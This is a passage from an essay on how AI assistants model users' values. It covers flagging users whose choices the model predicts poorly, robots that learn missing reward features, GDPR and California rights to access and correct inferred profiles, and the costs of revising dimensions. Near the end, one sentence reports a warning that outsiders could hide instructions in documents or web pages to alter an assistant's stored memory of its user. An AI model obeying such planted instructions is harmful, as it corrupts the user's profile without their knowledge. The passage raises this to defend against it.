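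The developer flags every case in which the model gets 20 or fewer of a user's 40 choices on a topic right. This happens by chance for about 6 in 10,000 users whom the model predicts normally, so a typical topic has about six flags. For the 200 users it happens 56 percent of the time, which brings the family topic to about 118 flags. A single flag could be chance, but 118 on one topic suggest that a dimension is missing. The developer can then ask those users what they care about. The developer can also show them some of the same pairs again, since people who choose at random will often change their answers, while the woman will repeat hers.

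This check detects erasure much better than distortion. If the model misrecords the 200 users' value as a dislike of directness, and that lets it predict 70 percent of their family choices correctly, the developer would flag only about one of those users.

Robotics researchers have already built a system that notices a gap in its list and asks a person to fill it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, consider a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee over a laptop until a person pushes it away. The software assumes that people choose a correction with probability proportional to

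e^(β × how good the correction is on the robot's current features)

and estimates β from the push. A high β means that the current features explain the correction, so the software adjusts their weights. If β falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. She guides the arm from above the laptop to a safe distance several times, and the software learns a quantity that decreases along each path. It adds this to the list and then uses it to reinterpret the original push.

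Bobu and colleagues found that this took less human input than learning from demonstrations of the whole task and worked better in new situations. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to let a person teach several features in turn. In another approach, *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about before asking for demonstrations, so it must already have a word for that feature.

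An assistant could ask the woman to order a few answers from most to least dutiful, much as the person guides the arm away from the laptop. It would need to represent the answers in enough detail to distinguish more dutiful ones from less dutiful ones. A low β is also ambiguous in the same way as a flag, because a careless push looks much like one prompted by a missing feature.

Users can object to a list of dimensions more easily if they can see it and know when it changes. Wojtowicz and colleagues published their dimensions in full, including descriptions of both ends of each one. A developer could also publish its full list, with a version number, a date and a log of changes, such as "version 4 separates duties to relatives from respect for authority". The APA's plan to update the DSM online in regular cycles is a precedent. If each profile also recorded which version produced it, a user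 whose advice got worse could check whether the dimensions had changed.

### What data protection law reaches

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people see and correct their personal data, including what a company has inferred about them. Under Article 15, the woman can ask for her profile and the categories the company has placed her in. The company can withhold some details to protect trade secrets, but can't refuse her whole request on those grounds. Article 16 lets her have inaccurate data corrected. Her right to take data to another service covers what she provided and what the company observed, but not what it inferred.

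*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) applies these rules to AI memory. In its example, a user with a gluten allergy asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake, and the assistant wrongly concludes that the user is no longer allergic. The company can usually search and correct the user's saved profile, unlike the contents of a trained model. California's privacy law also gives people a right to correct their data, and it expressly counts inferences used to profile them as personal information. These rights therefore cover a user's own weights fairly well, but they are much less useful against the shared scoring functions, which describe answers rather than any particular person.

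Whether an entry is accurate can depend on what it is for. *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA), describes a case about gender data that had been wrong since they were first entered in a Hungarian public register. The authorities had demanded proof of surgery before correcting the entry. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) said that accuracy must be judged by the purpose for which the data were collected. If that purpose was to identify the person, the entry would appear to refer to lived gender identity. Hungary also couldn't limit the right to correction by citing its lack of a legal procedure for recognising a change of gender.

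This test could help either side in a dispute over a user model. If the company's purpose is to describe what the woman values, "dislikes directness" is false. If its purpose is to predict which answers she will pick, the company can reply that the entry predicts 70 percent of them. A request to correct an entry can also become a dispute about what the category means. In a later Hungarian case, the claimant argued that a register should record the claimant's lived identity because the field said "sex", not "sex at birth".

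The GDPR offers less to someone whose value fits no existing category. Article 16 lets people complete incomplete data with a supplementary statement. For example, a patient whom a clinic's software has put in a high-risk group for heart disease could add the result of a more thorough examination, even if the grouping is statistically correct. This is the closest the GDPR comes to a write-in field, but it doesn't oblige a company to create a new dimension from the statement. The law is better at removing categories, because it requires companies to collect no more data than they need. In January 2025, the EU's Court of Justice found that a French railway company did not need to know whether customers were "Monsieur" or "Madame" to sell them tickets.

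Parts of the GDPR may soon change. On 21 October, the Council of the EU announced the member states' position on simplifying it (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states want to keep the existing definition of personal data. That definition determines which profiles these rights cover. The governments still have to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament.

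### The costs of revision

Every change to the list of dimensions makes profiles harder to compare over time. If a developer adds duties to kin, a user's weight on directness may go from −0.6 to zero even though she hasn't changed. A report comparing profiles from before and after the change would show that fewer users disliked directness. The developer can measure this effect by fitting both versions of the list to the same user choices, provided it has kept them. If users can define dimensions for themselves, equal weights on "helpfulness" may no longer mean the same thing for two users. A shared core list with optional additions would preserve some comparisons, much as libraries add Homosaurus terms alongside official subject headings.

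Revision also takes effort. Half the participants in the weights-to-words experiment on dilemmas needed more than 14 minutes, and few people would spend that long correcting an assistant before asking about a tax form. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports that three users recognised the profiles a system had inferred about them. They preferred adjusting six sliders to completing a long checklist, and wanted one profile they could adapt to different tasks. Three people are too few to establish what most users want, but a short default list is a sensible start. The developer could save detailed questions for topics where the model keeps failing, so that it asks the woman about her family but not about her spreadsheets.

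A more accurate profile is usually more revealing. "Puts her father before her career" would be far more useful to a company selling home care than "dislikes directness". If she puts him first for religious reasons, EU law treats the information as especially sensitive, even when a system has only inferred it. To track errors or compare versions, the company has to keep a history of individual choices, which increases the damage from a leak. The company could limit this by deleting choices after a fixed period, but then it couldn't refit old profiles to a new list of dimensions.

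Finally, people can edit profiles dishonestly. This hardly matters if a profile affects only the advice given to the user, who may ask for whatever kind she likes. It matters more if an insurer or employer also relies on the profile. Loomba and Leong warn that outsiders could also change what an assistant stores about its user by hiding instructions in a document or web page. And if write-ins influence the list that everyone shares, an organised group could submit its own proposals in bulk. A developer can reduce that risk by applying each new dimension only to the users who asked for it, and adding it to the shared list once enough unconnected people have requested it. Users with rare values would then have to keep requesting their dimensions individually.
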